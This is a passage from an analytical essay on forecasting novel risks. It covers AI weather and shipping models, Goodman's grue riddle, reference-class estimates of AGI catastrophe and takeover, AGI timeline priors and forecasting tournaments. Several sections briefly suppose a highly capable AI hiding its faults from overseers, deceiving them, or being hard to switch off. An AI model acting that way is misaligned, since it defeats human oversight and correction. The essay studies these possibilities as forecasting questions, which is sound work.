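Weather forecasting offers a direct comparison between physics-based and AI models. Physics-based models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Most AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Engelke and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which AI models generalised less well than physics-based models to record-breaking events.

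One of them later appeared in a journal as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). It compares three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The test cases were all the times in 2020 when heat, cold or wind at a location on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. There were 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

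Across all weather in 2020, two of the three AI models predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three predicted wind better. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near the most extreme weather in the training data.

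Evidence from individual events is less consistent. According to a 2026 talk by Zhang and his co-authors, AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues also mention that the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred in other regions.

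Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison with HRES was between different kinds of forecast. AI models that learn by minimising squared error forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If temperatures of 34 and 40 degrees are equally likely, such a model forecasts 37, although there is a 50% chance of breaking a record of 38. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome, which may be the extreme one. So an AI model can understate extremes because it was trained to forecast the average, even if it has learned the risk correctly.

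Wessel and colleagues therefore used land temperatures from 2022 to compare models that give a range of possible outcomes. One was the European Centre's ensemble, a set of physics-based simulations. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every simulation in the ensemble. The figures were 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen, both AI models. Both also gave more accurate probabilities for records than the European Centre's ensemble did.

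A simple statistical correction, fitted to the ensemble's earlier forecasts, reduced the ensemble's misses to between 9 and 16 per cent. Much of its trouble with records therefore came from errors that could be detected in its past forecasts. The AI models still gave better probabilities than the corrected ensemble.

The ranking also depends on how researchers measure what happened. Two standard reconstructions of 2022's weather contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but only 317,268 are in both. Against one reconstruction, the physics ensemble gave better probabilities for records at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, although they still missed about half of the records.

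Results for tropical cyclones are also mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, on cyclones from 2025 in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. FGN predicted the paths of about 90 per cent of 41 storms better than the physics ensemble, but it tended to underestimate their strongest winds, which the ensemble predicted more accurately. An earlier AI model, Pangu-Weather, also predicted cyclone paths better overall than physics-based models, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that it did worse on rare sudden turns.

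Wessel and colleagues say that their results, which cover only one variable in one year, don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Still, AI models can clearly forecast some weather records better than a model built on physical laws. These AI models had two advantages that a forecaster with data on ten past technologies lacks. They learned from decades of weather across the whole world, so a record in one place could resemble ordinary weather in another, and physics-based methods supplied the starting conditions for their forecasts.

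### Slower ships

In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) compared machine learning with engineering theory for forecasting the effect of a change. They predicted the yearly fuel use of cargo ships from tracking data and ship characteristics, then asked how much fuel the ships would save by sailing more slowly.

In the standard engineering calculation, the power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed. At 90 per cent of its usual speed, a ship needs 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the power, but it takes 11 per cent longer to arrive. If its main engine stays equally efficient, the ship uses 81 per cent as much fuel for the trip.

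The models learned from data for 2019 and 2020, and Kasahara and colleagues tested them on 2021. The table shows the results for dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal and iron ore. The last column comes from an illustrative calculation that weighs savings in fuel and carbon against the cost of longer voyages.

| Model | Error in total fuel use in 2021 | Predicted saving from lower speeds | Does slowing down pay? |
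|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering calculation | 6.5% too high | the benchmark | yes |
| Engineering equation fitted to the data, with a constraint on engine efficiency | within a few per cent | close to the benchmark | yes |
| The same equation without the constraint | within a few per cent | much smaller | no |
| Machine learning | within a few per cent | almost none | no |

The engineering calculation had the largest error in total fuel use, but the more accurate machine-learning models led to the opposite recommendation about slowing down. Their accuracy on yearly totals was weak evidence of whether they had learned the effect of speed.

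Distance from past cases gave little warning. When Kasahara and colleagues reduced every ship's speed by 10 per cent, the share of cases farther from the centre of the machine-learning model's data than 95 per cent of the real cases rose only from 5 to 6 per cent. Tree-based models make flat forecasts beyond the edge of their data, but this explained only a small part of the missing response.

They also trained models on one type of ship and tested them on another. Container ships are faster than dry bulk ships and have different hulls and engines. Simple rescaled versions of the engineering calculation predicted total fuel use within a few per cent in both directions. Errors generally grew as the models became more flexible, and pure machine learning did worst.

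This test is better evidence for theory than the one on slower sailing, because Kasahara and colleagues knew how much fuel the other ships had used. Nobody observed the same fleet sailing 10 per cent more slowly, so the slower-sailing test used the engineering calculation itself as the benchmark. That benchmark is open to question, partly because the fitted equation matched it only with a constraint that failed a statistical test. Also, when Kasahara and colleagues hid the slowest or fastest quarter of dry bulk ships, machine learning predicted the hidden ships' total fuel use considerably better than models with the cube law built in. For container ships, however, models based on the engineering calculation did well on the same test.

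The study therefore supports using well-tested theory to extrapolate from one type of ship to another, but it doesn't establish how much fuel slower sailing would save. An engineering equation wasn't enough on its own, because the version without the constraint lost most of the response to speed.

### Components of the risk from advanced AI

People can at least agree on the main parts of the mechanism for ships, but for advanced AI they disagree about what the parts are and how they interact. Someone who expects a rapid takeoff might draw an arrow from an AI system's ability to the speed at which it improves its successors. Someone else might think the cost of experiments and computing power matters far more. They would need different diagrams, and transportability can't be used to determine which one is right.

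Some components have their own evidence. A forecaster can use several decades of computing hardware prices to estimate what a given amount of computing will cost in a few years. That forecast still extrapolates a trend, and it doesn't show what an AI system will be able to do with the hardware.

Researchers in aviation, medicine and nuclear power have also long studied human error, including how often people skip checks, misread instruments or ignore alarms. The people who build and operate AI systems will probably make similar mistakes. But Lucas's warning applies here, because operators may check less carefully once a system has worked well for months.

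Evidence from many industries shows that competing firms sometimes cut back on safety to keep up with a rival, and sometimes improve it because they would lose customers after an accident. To decide which is more likely for AI, a forecaster would need to know whether customers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one and who pays for the damage from an accident.

Other components have no comparable evidence. These include whether a system much more capable than its overseers would keep pursuing the aims it showed in testing, whether it could hide its faults from them, and how quickly it could improve itself. Experiments on current systems provide some evidence about weaker versions of these behaviours. To apply these results to a far more capable system, a forecaster has to assume that greater ability doesn't change the mechanism, and disagreements are often about this assumption.

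Evidence about the familiar steps can still put an upper limit on the estimated risk from a particular sequence of events. In one such sequence, a company releases a system before finishing its tests, reviewers miss a dangerous fault, and the fault causes a catastrophe. If the chance of an early release is at most 40 per cent, and the chance that reviewers then miss such a fault is at most 30 per cent, the chance of both is at most 12 per cent. Without evidence about the last step, the chance of a catastrophe through this sequence could be anywhere from 0 to 12 per cent.

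The 30 per cent would have to be based on evidence about rushed releases, because reviewers with less time are likely to miss more. The 12 per cent limit also covers only this sequence. The total risk could be higher if a system could cause a catastrophe during training or after being stolen, just as the pub's flood risk could be higher than its record of rain floods implied.

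## Which past regularities can be projected

A forecaster who assumes that greater ability won't change a mechanism extends a past regularity to a new case. Past cases always fit many regularities, some of which imply conflicting predictions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) and asked what makes a description projectible, meaning that its past instances support predictions about new ones.

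### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented a rival word, "grue", whose definition depends on a future date, such as 1 January 2100. Things examined before that date are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue. A stone doesn't have to change colour to be grue, since an emerald first dug up in 2150 would be grue if it had always been blue.

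An object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so they are all grue as well. If they support the claim that all emeralds are green, they also support the claim that all emeralds are grue. But the first claim implies that an emerald first examined in 2150 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

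The philosopher John Norton (2004) points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that part of this problem goes back at least to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that bread might stop nourishing people, however often it had done so before. Goodman's new contribution was an argument that we can't rule out words like "grue" just because their definitions mention a date. He defined a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so to her the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a date. Each pair of words is defined from the other in the same way, so a rule based only on the form of the definitions can't favour either pair.

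### Two descriptions of one safe record

Suppose a forecaster lists 1,000 past technologies. None of them destroyed humanity, and all of them were less capable than the people who made them. She could conclude that no technology destroys humanity, or only that no technology less capable than its makers does. All 1,000 cases fit both generalisations. If each technology had independently had a 0.3 per cent chance of destroying humanity, there would have been about a 95 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, so she might take 0.3 per cent as an upper limit. (This ignores the fact that nobody would be left to record such a catastrophe.) She gets the same limit whichever generalisation she chooses, but it covers a technology more capable than its makers only if she chooses the first.

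The narrower generalisation implies nothing about more capable technologies, whereas "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" make conflicting predictions about new stones. A true counterpart of "grue" would be an invented word such as "tame", defined to cover any technology that is less capable than its makers and spares humanity, or is at least as capable and destroys humanity. All 1,000 past technologies are tame, but a technology more capable than its makers would be tame only if it destroyed humanity.

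The forecaster has to choose which features to record before she can measure how far a new case is from past ones. As with the landlord's column for electric cars, the new technology falls outside the convex hull of past cases only if she records whether each technology is less capable than its makers.

Her choice of scale matters in the same way. The ten technologies in the earlier example have scores from 1 to 10, and the eleventh has a score of 20. Suppose a second scale matches the first up to 10, then rises by one point for every ten points on the first, so that 20 becomes 11. The ten past technologies have the same scores on both scales, so least squares gives the same formula, y = 1.53 + 0.83x. For the eleventh technology, the formula predicts an accident rate of 18.1 per cent on the first scale and 10.7 per cent on the second. On the second scale, the eleventh technology is also only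 one point from technology 10, so it falls just within the area of applicability.

Each scale seems to change at 10 to someone used to the other. That is why the second scale seems contrived to us, but someone who had always used it would find that, on the first scale, each of her points suddenly counts as ten. A line that is straight on one scale bends at 10 on the other, so this is another case of curves that agree on the data and disagree beyond it, but here the choice of scale hides the disagreement.

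### Words with a long history

Goodman's own solution relied on how people have used words in the past. People have often used "green" to generalise from things they had seen to things they hadn't, but nobody has used "grue" that way. Goodman called words with a history like that of "green" entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict about new cases, he preferred the one with the better entrenched words.

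This gives the expected answer for emeralds. However, a community that had always used "grue" would be equally entitled to expect blue emeralds after 2100. Goodman accepted that the validity of induction depends on linguistic practice, but that may not satisfy someone who wants to know what colour the emeralds will be.

The rule is even harder to defend for a technology without precedent. People have long generalised about technologies, but rarely about "technologies less capable than their makers", because every technology fitted that description. Entrenchment therefore favours generalisations about all technologies merely because no exception has appeared yet. In the 1770s, it would have favoured "air" and "earth", which scholars had used for some two thousand years, over the new vocabulary of chemistry.

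Goodman allowed a new word to inherit entrenchment from related older ones. People have often predicted that a more capable army or firm would defeat a less capable one, so "capable" has a long history too. If the narrower generalisation inherits that history, it may be better entrenched than the broader one. Whether it inherits that history depends on which older uses the forecaster considers related, which is again a choice of description.

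### Natural kinds

Other philosophers look for the difference between "green" and "grue" in the world instead of in vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes a natural kind as a grouping that doesn't depend on humans, and gives the chemical elements as the standard example. Quine (1969) bases the preference for "green" on similarity, since two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. He concedes that this sense of similarity may be subjective.

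Quine also argues that a description can be projectible even if its complement is not. Black ravens are evidence about other ravens, but "things that aren't ravens" covers bananas, clouds and bicycles, which have little in common. Similarly, technologies less capable than their makers might form a useful class even if the more capable ones do not. A forecaster who builds a reference class of unprecedented technologies faces the same problem, because technologies that were each unlike what came before need not resemble one another.

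In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) objects that there is no universal account of natural kinds. In practice, scientists identify kinds from the central terms of their current theories. "Technology" is a poor candidate for a natural kind, since it groups ploughs, vaccines and missiles together because people made them for some purpose.

Khalidi (2013) describes how scientists refine categories that don't match real divisions in nature, looking for groups that share important, projectible properties. They might eventually replace "technology" with a category such as "things that make copies of themselves", which would put computer viruses with biological ones. But to find out whether the members of a new group behave alike, scientists need to examine several of them, and they can't do that when a case is the first of its kind. If a natural kind is just a group whose properties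 are projectible, calling a group a natural kind assumes what the forecaster wants to find out.

### Facts that license a forecast

In his material theory of induction, Norton proposes that every good induction is justified by facts specific to its subject matter, and that no general rule can justify it. Chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, but if a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is better because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

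The theory also explains why the same base rate can justify different forecasts in different cases. For centuries, nobody had turned lead into gold or made organic matter from inorganic matter, so both had a success rate of zero. Norton points out that modern chemistry gave people grounds to treat the first failure as permanent, but showed that there was no chemical barrier to making organic matter.

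Suppose no appliance in the landlord's building has ever caused a fire, and all of them ran on fused circuits. The new tenant's car charger will bypass the fuses. Every past case fits both "no appliance here causes fires" and "no appliance on a fused circuit causes fires." If the fuses prevented the fires, the record supports only the second claim and doesn't cover the charger. If the appliances never drew enough current to start a fire, the charger may still be dangerous because it may draw more.

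The landlord can find out more by deliberately overloading a circuit to see whether the fuse works. Norton sees this as a major advantage of the material theory, because people who doubt a particular fact can gather more evidence about it, while the reliability of a general rule of induction is hard to assess.

For a technology without precedent, the forecaster would therefore ask why past technologies didn't destroy humanity. Many could harm only people nearby. If that explains the safe record, the record may extend to any new technology with the same limit, however capable. If people instead prevented disasters by noticing faults and correcting them, the record extends only to technologies that people can still correct. If the forecaster can't identify any fact that made past technologies safe and also holds for the new one, on this theory she has no grounds for projecting their safety,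 even from 1,000 cases.

These facts need support too. People usually learn them by induction, which requires further facts. Norton replies that following such a chain is an ordinary part of science, and that it may end in facts of experience that need no further justification, though he leaves open how it ends. The chain runs through well-tested chemistry for the melting point of bismuth, but for a new technology it may lead almost immediately to something nobody has tested.

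*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that central disputes about induction depend on normative judgments about its proper aims and standards, not on material facts. Two engineers might agree on everything known about the charger but disagree about how much evidence they need to conclude that it is safe. Learning more about fuses might not resolve that disagreement.

### Whether the riddle forbids ordinary forecasts

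The riddle gives no special reason to distrust forecasts about AI, because the same reasoning would rule out almost any forecast. A sceptic might argue that all past technologies were tame as well as harmless, so the record supports catastrophe as strongly as safety, and we can learn nothing about advanced AI from base rates. That argument would also prevent the lender from forecasting tomorrow's loans, because the 920 borrowers in the lender's files who repaid also fit the description "repays if she applied before tomorrow, and defaults otherwise".

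Norton argues that the symmetry between "green" and "grue" breaks down once other facts are available. Gems of the same type generally have the same colour, but gemologists have found no similar constancy for properties like grue. A critic could redefine the terms of gemology in the same way, and then those of every other science. Norton responds that this would probably restate the same facts in different notation. He compares it to all lengths and times doubling overnight while all masses halve. Apart from gravity, which he sets aside, no law of physics would reveal the change, so he thinks the descriptions with and without it describe the same world.

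The sceptic thinks people might really die, which is more than a change of notation, so she needs a fact that makes capability relevant to whether past safety will continue. The lender has good reason to think that tomorrow's date makes no difference to whether people repay. Capability, however, could affect safety, because people have often prevented accidents by noticing a problem and switching off a machine, and a machine that could outwit them might be harder to switch off.

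This is a reason to doubt that the safe record extends to more capable technologies, but it comes from a hypothesis about causes, not from the riddle. It supports choosing the narrower generalisation, which implies nothing about those technologies. It doesn't support predicting that they will be tame, because losing one safeguard doesn't guarantee a disaster.

### Cases that share some patterns with the past

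A new case usually shares some features with past ones. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, distinguish inputs that share all, some or none of their patterns with a model's training data. They use "pattern" to mean a regularity that lets the data be described more briefly than by listing every detail.

Researchers trained a neural network to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using images from one Dutch hospital. They then tested it on images from another hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the network scored 0.98 on new slides from the first hospital and 0.94 on slides from the second. The first hospital's images alone could not show whether the network had learned what cancer looks like in general or only what it looks like with that hospital's stain. The high score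 on the second hospital's slides is evidence that the network relied largely on features common to slides from both hospitals.

Pizzochero and Ratti also measured how far the second hospital's images were from the training images, using the network's internal representation and a scale from 0 to 1. With ten nearest neighbours, the median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. This distance is a proxy for shared patterns, which can't be inspected directly. Like the feature weights behind the area of applicability, it also depends on what mattered in past cases, so it may miss what is new about a novel case. The second hospital's slides still showed lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, so the test covers only modest novelty.

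Pizzochero and Ratti argue that if an input shared no patterns with the training data, nothing in the training would connect it to the right answer, and a correct output would be luck. They distinguish this from Einstein's prediction that gravity bends starlight. His theory depended partly on principles, such as the equivalence principle, that didn't come from the data it had to fit, whereas machine-learning models generally have only generic constraints besides their training data.

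A base-rate model of technologies doesn't specify which past regularities will hold in new cases. A system more capable than its makers would still share some patterns with older technologies, such as operators sometimes skipping checks, and past cases are evidence about those patterns. But the fact that older technologies never destroyed humanity is evidence about the new system only if it shares whatever kept them from doing so.

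## Base rates applied to advanced AI

Some forecasters have calculated base rates for advanced AI while admitting that it has no close precedent. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for AI more capable than people and uses them to estimate the chance that such AI would cause human extinction within fifty years and the share of human resources it would come to control. Freitas-Groff offers the results as a starting point that people should adjust in light of other evidence.

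### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

The table gives his fifty-year estimates for extinction. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary weighted average. The geometric mean multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, which reduces the influence of a few high values.

| Reference class | What it measures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0.52% |
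| Threatening inventions | extinctions caused so far (none) | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI systems to date | deaths in incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | estimated risk from asteroids, pandemics and so on | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| All classes together | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

(A geometric mean can't normally exceed an arithmetic one. It does for AI systems because Freitas-Groff replaced estimates of zero only when calculating the geometric mean.)

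The base rate at which a species causes extinctions depends on which species are in the reference class. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, died out after humans reached their habitats, so the rate is 50 per cent if the class is humans alone. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions, so the average for a great ape is about 6 per cent. For the roughly 450 species of primate, it is 0.1 per cent. To choose among these figures, a forecaster has to decide whether advanced AI would resemble humans in whatever made them so destructive, which can't be determined from the list of extinctions.

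Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 per cent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia. If sudden arrival explains the difference, the speed of an AI takeoff could matter too, although animals and people might be vulnerable for different reasons.

No past invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from the number of past inventions and a prior, the probability distribution a Bayesian model starts with before any data are included. With Freitas-Groff's prior and n harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 1 ÷ (2n + 2). He counted inventions that might have seemed threatening at the time. Grouping them into broad categories gives about nine and a risk of 5 per cent, while counting them individually gives about 81 and a risk of 0.6 per cent. Another common prior,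 which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives 1 ÷ (n + 2) and nearly doubles the two risks, to 9 and 1.2 per cent.

The estimate from AI incidents is even weaker. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the number of deaths in recorded incidents. The normal and log-normal curves put the yearly chance of 8 billion deaths at effectively zero. A heavy-tailed Pareto curve put it between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on whether he counted only people killed directly or also those killed indirectly or repressed. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he considers this reference class uninformative about extinction.

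### Combining the classes

The two overall means, 3.75 and 0.032 per cent, come from the same estimates but differ by a factor of more than 100. Suppose one class gives a risk of 10 per cent and another gives 0.001 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is about 5 per cent and their geometric mean is 0.1 per cent. If the forecaster thinks that exactly one class gives the right risk, and that each is equally likely to be that class, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are rough measurements of the same risk, each wrong by some unknown factor. It is hard to say which of these assumptions fits a comparison between mammoths and asteroids.

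With an arithmetic mean, the estimate depends mostly on the weight given to the reference class with the highest risk. Giving newly capable species and known extinction threats half the weight each produces a risk of 3.3 per cent. Giving species only a tenth of the weight produces 0.67 per cent. Freitas-Groff gives species the most weight and known threats the second most, and describes the choice as a matter of judgment.

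Freitas-Groff finds risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined and interpreted. Critics call such exercises "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one class with another. He agrees that there is plenty of room for this, but thinks the exercise still shows which comparisons someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. Only the megafauna extinctions, without dividing by the number of other apes or primates, give a chance of extinction near or above one half.

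The average share of resources under AI control is much higher, at 16 per cent using the arithmetic mean and 26 per cent using the geometric mean. These figures combine very different things, including the land humans use, the wealth of governments and companies, and the work machines might do. In the comments on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff explains that people could keep their autonomy even if AI systems managed a large share of resources, as long as people decided how the systems used them.

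One commenter there proposed a closer comparison, between people facing AI and other human species facing *Homo sapiens*. Freitas-Groff estimated that our species might have driven one of about 18 others to extinction, or 6 per cent, but left the class out because the evidence was too unclear. Another commenter argued that AI differed too much from every listed class for the numbers to be reassuring. Freitas-Groff wrote that his final estimates were higher than those in the report, so he relied partly on other evidence.

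### A forecast of arrival that is nearly all prior

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a similar approach to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He bases his model on an imagined person who has been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, and who hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

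In its simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster first chooses a first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance that AGI arrives in the first year of research. After n years of failure, with Davidson's preferred settings, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (N + n). The chance of another failure is therefore (N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n), and for the year after that it is (N + n) ÷ (N + n + 1). Multiplying these fractions for m years cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance that AGI arrives within m years is

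m ÷ (N + n + m − 1).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The table compares the chance of success in those 16 years with the chance the same model would have given for the first 16 years of research.

| First-trial probability | First 16 years of research | 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
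| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The first row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year. Davidson rejects this rule because ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. His central value for the first-trial probability is 1/300, and with that value 64 years of failure reduce the chance by less than one percentage point. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability.

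Davidson chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 with the help of four reference classes. One contains 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects, which took a median of 75 years. His probability implies even odds of success only after 299 years, so he evidently did not apply that median directly. He calls his arguments from all four classes fairly weak, and says that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

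The forecast also depends on how a trial is defined. If each trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total research done so far, the central forecast for 2036 rises from 4 to 8 per cent. If it is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the forecast rises to 15 per cent. Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly, which would fit many trials into a few years. He combined the three versions with a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible and some weight on a later start date, and got 8 per cent. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 per cent. In Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the combined forecast reaches 10 per cent in about 2044 and 50 per cent only after 2100.

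A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, and called the prior "useless". Davidson argues that the trials need not be real. He says a forecaster can treat the model as a long-tailed distribution over the total effort that AGI will require, and that the results depend more on the inputs than on the distribution's shape. This answers the objection about trials, but the forecaster still needs a reason to choose 1/300 over 1/100 or 1/1,000.

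The model also ignores progress short of AGI, so the calendar-year version counts 2021 to 2025 as five more failures. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent, although AI systems improved enormously in those years. In 2021, Davidson listed the lack of evidence about progress as a weakness and thought it made his near-term forecasts too high, because existing systems were so far from AGI. It now probably makes them too low. Forecasters can instead extrapolate measured abilities, as with METR's time horizons, though they must choose a curve and a starting date. No such data series exists for catastrophe, so Freitas-Groff's estimates cannot be replaced in the same way.

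### Is AI outside the range of history?

Some critics of arguments about AI risk object to treating AI as an exception to historical patterns. They argue that a worried forecaster can dismiss any precedent by imagining a sufficiently capable system, and that nothing today's systems do could prove her wrong. If someone points out that people have contained earlier dangers or that computing power is scarce, she can reply that a superintelligent system would outwit people and find a way around the shortage. The critics add that abstract arguments about unprecedented events have a poor record, and that historians still disagree about the causes of even well-documented events.

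Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the comparison with history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people had to find uses for them and reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them. On this view, AI models could improve rapidly without changing the world as quickly, and people will have time to respond to problems.

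The best reply to the charge of untestability is to name the feature that makes AI different and predict what should follow from it. If AI will make old records of human achievement obsolete, much as railways made travel times by horse obsolete, then new companies that rely heavily on AI should grow faster or fail less often than similar companies that don't. Someone who fears that capable systems will deceive their overseers can predict that deception will become more common or harder to detect as models improve. Anyone can check these predictions, and they could prove wrong. "A sufficiently intelligent system would find a way" implies nothing that we could check, so the critics are right to give it little weight.

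The case for using base rates also needs support. Freitas-Groff cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that forecasts based on similar cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of a plan. He argues that people facing a new problem should use a method that has worked on problems whose results they could observe. But most of those problems had many similar past cases, so expecting the method to work as well for advanced AI is another extrapolation from familiar cases to an unfamiliar one.

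In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo supports the use of reference classes but thinks that people often use their good reputation to justify weaker methods, such as assuming that anything that sounds like science fiction is unlikely. His rough impression is that only about 20 per cent of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. One reviewer of the post replied that the broader concept of an outside view often improved his predictions. Another found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns ("outside") and reasoning about mechanisms ("inside").

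The slow spread of electricity is good evidence about how quickly AI will be adopted by hospitals and law firms that have to retrain staff before they can use it. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that do AI research inside the company that built them, because far fewer people have to change how they work. A forecaster can therefore accept the historical record for one forecast about AI and reject it for another, as long as she can explain how the two cases differ.

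### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to study why informed people disagree so much. The participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. The long-term questions could not be scored until as late as 2100, so the Institute rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. The median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

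The Institute then brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views, and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group, all subject experts, gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. The two groups discussed their reasons at length, but neither moved much towards the other.

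They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The Institute expected one of the best questions to close the gap by about 1 percentage point, or 5 per cent of it. Different expectations about the next few years therefore explain little of the disagreement. Some of the rest may be about evidence that will appear only after 2030, but starting assumptions clearly mattered too. The sceptics tended to begin with how slowly the world usually changes and how hard it would be to kill everyone, and the two groups disagreed about who had the burden of proof.

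The gap was much smaller over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent to severe harm from AI within a thousand years, and the concerned gave 40 per cent. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics therefore accepted that AI could be dangerous, and much of the dispute was about what could happen by 2100.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

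Some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the participants underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also expected slower progress than occurred on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the superforecasters were again further off. In 2026 the Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert in its newer surveys also appeared to be underestimating progress.

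Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Hardware trends have misled people too. The chip industry's roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 projected much faster processors than engineers managed to build, although the industry described these figures as targets.

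The recent errors are a good reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks than forecasters did in 2022, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that very powerful AI will arrive by 2100, and a 0.15 per cent chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it does. Her total risk is 0.12 per cent. If benchmark results convince her that powerful AI is certain to arrive, the total rises only to 0.15 per cent. To reach the concerned group's 20 per cent, she would have to think powerful AI far more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives, and mathematics test scores are poor evidence about that.

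Nobody can score the forecasts of catastrophe in the same way. The sceptics put the probability of reaching 2100 without one at 99.88 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 80 per cent. If no catastrophe happens by then, the result will favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1, and it will come too late to help anyone decide what to do about AI now.

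## Whether novel events can be given probabilities

The sceptical and concerned forecasters disagreed widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but both groups thought it reasonable to give a number. Several economists have argued that there is no basis for assigning probabilities to events unlike those on record. Others reply that anyone who has to act under uncertainty already relies on a probability and might as well state it.

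### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

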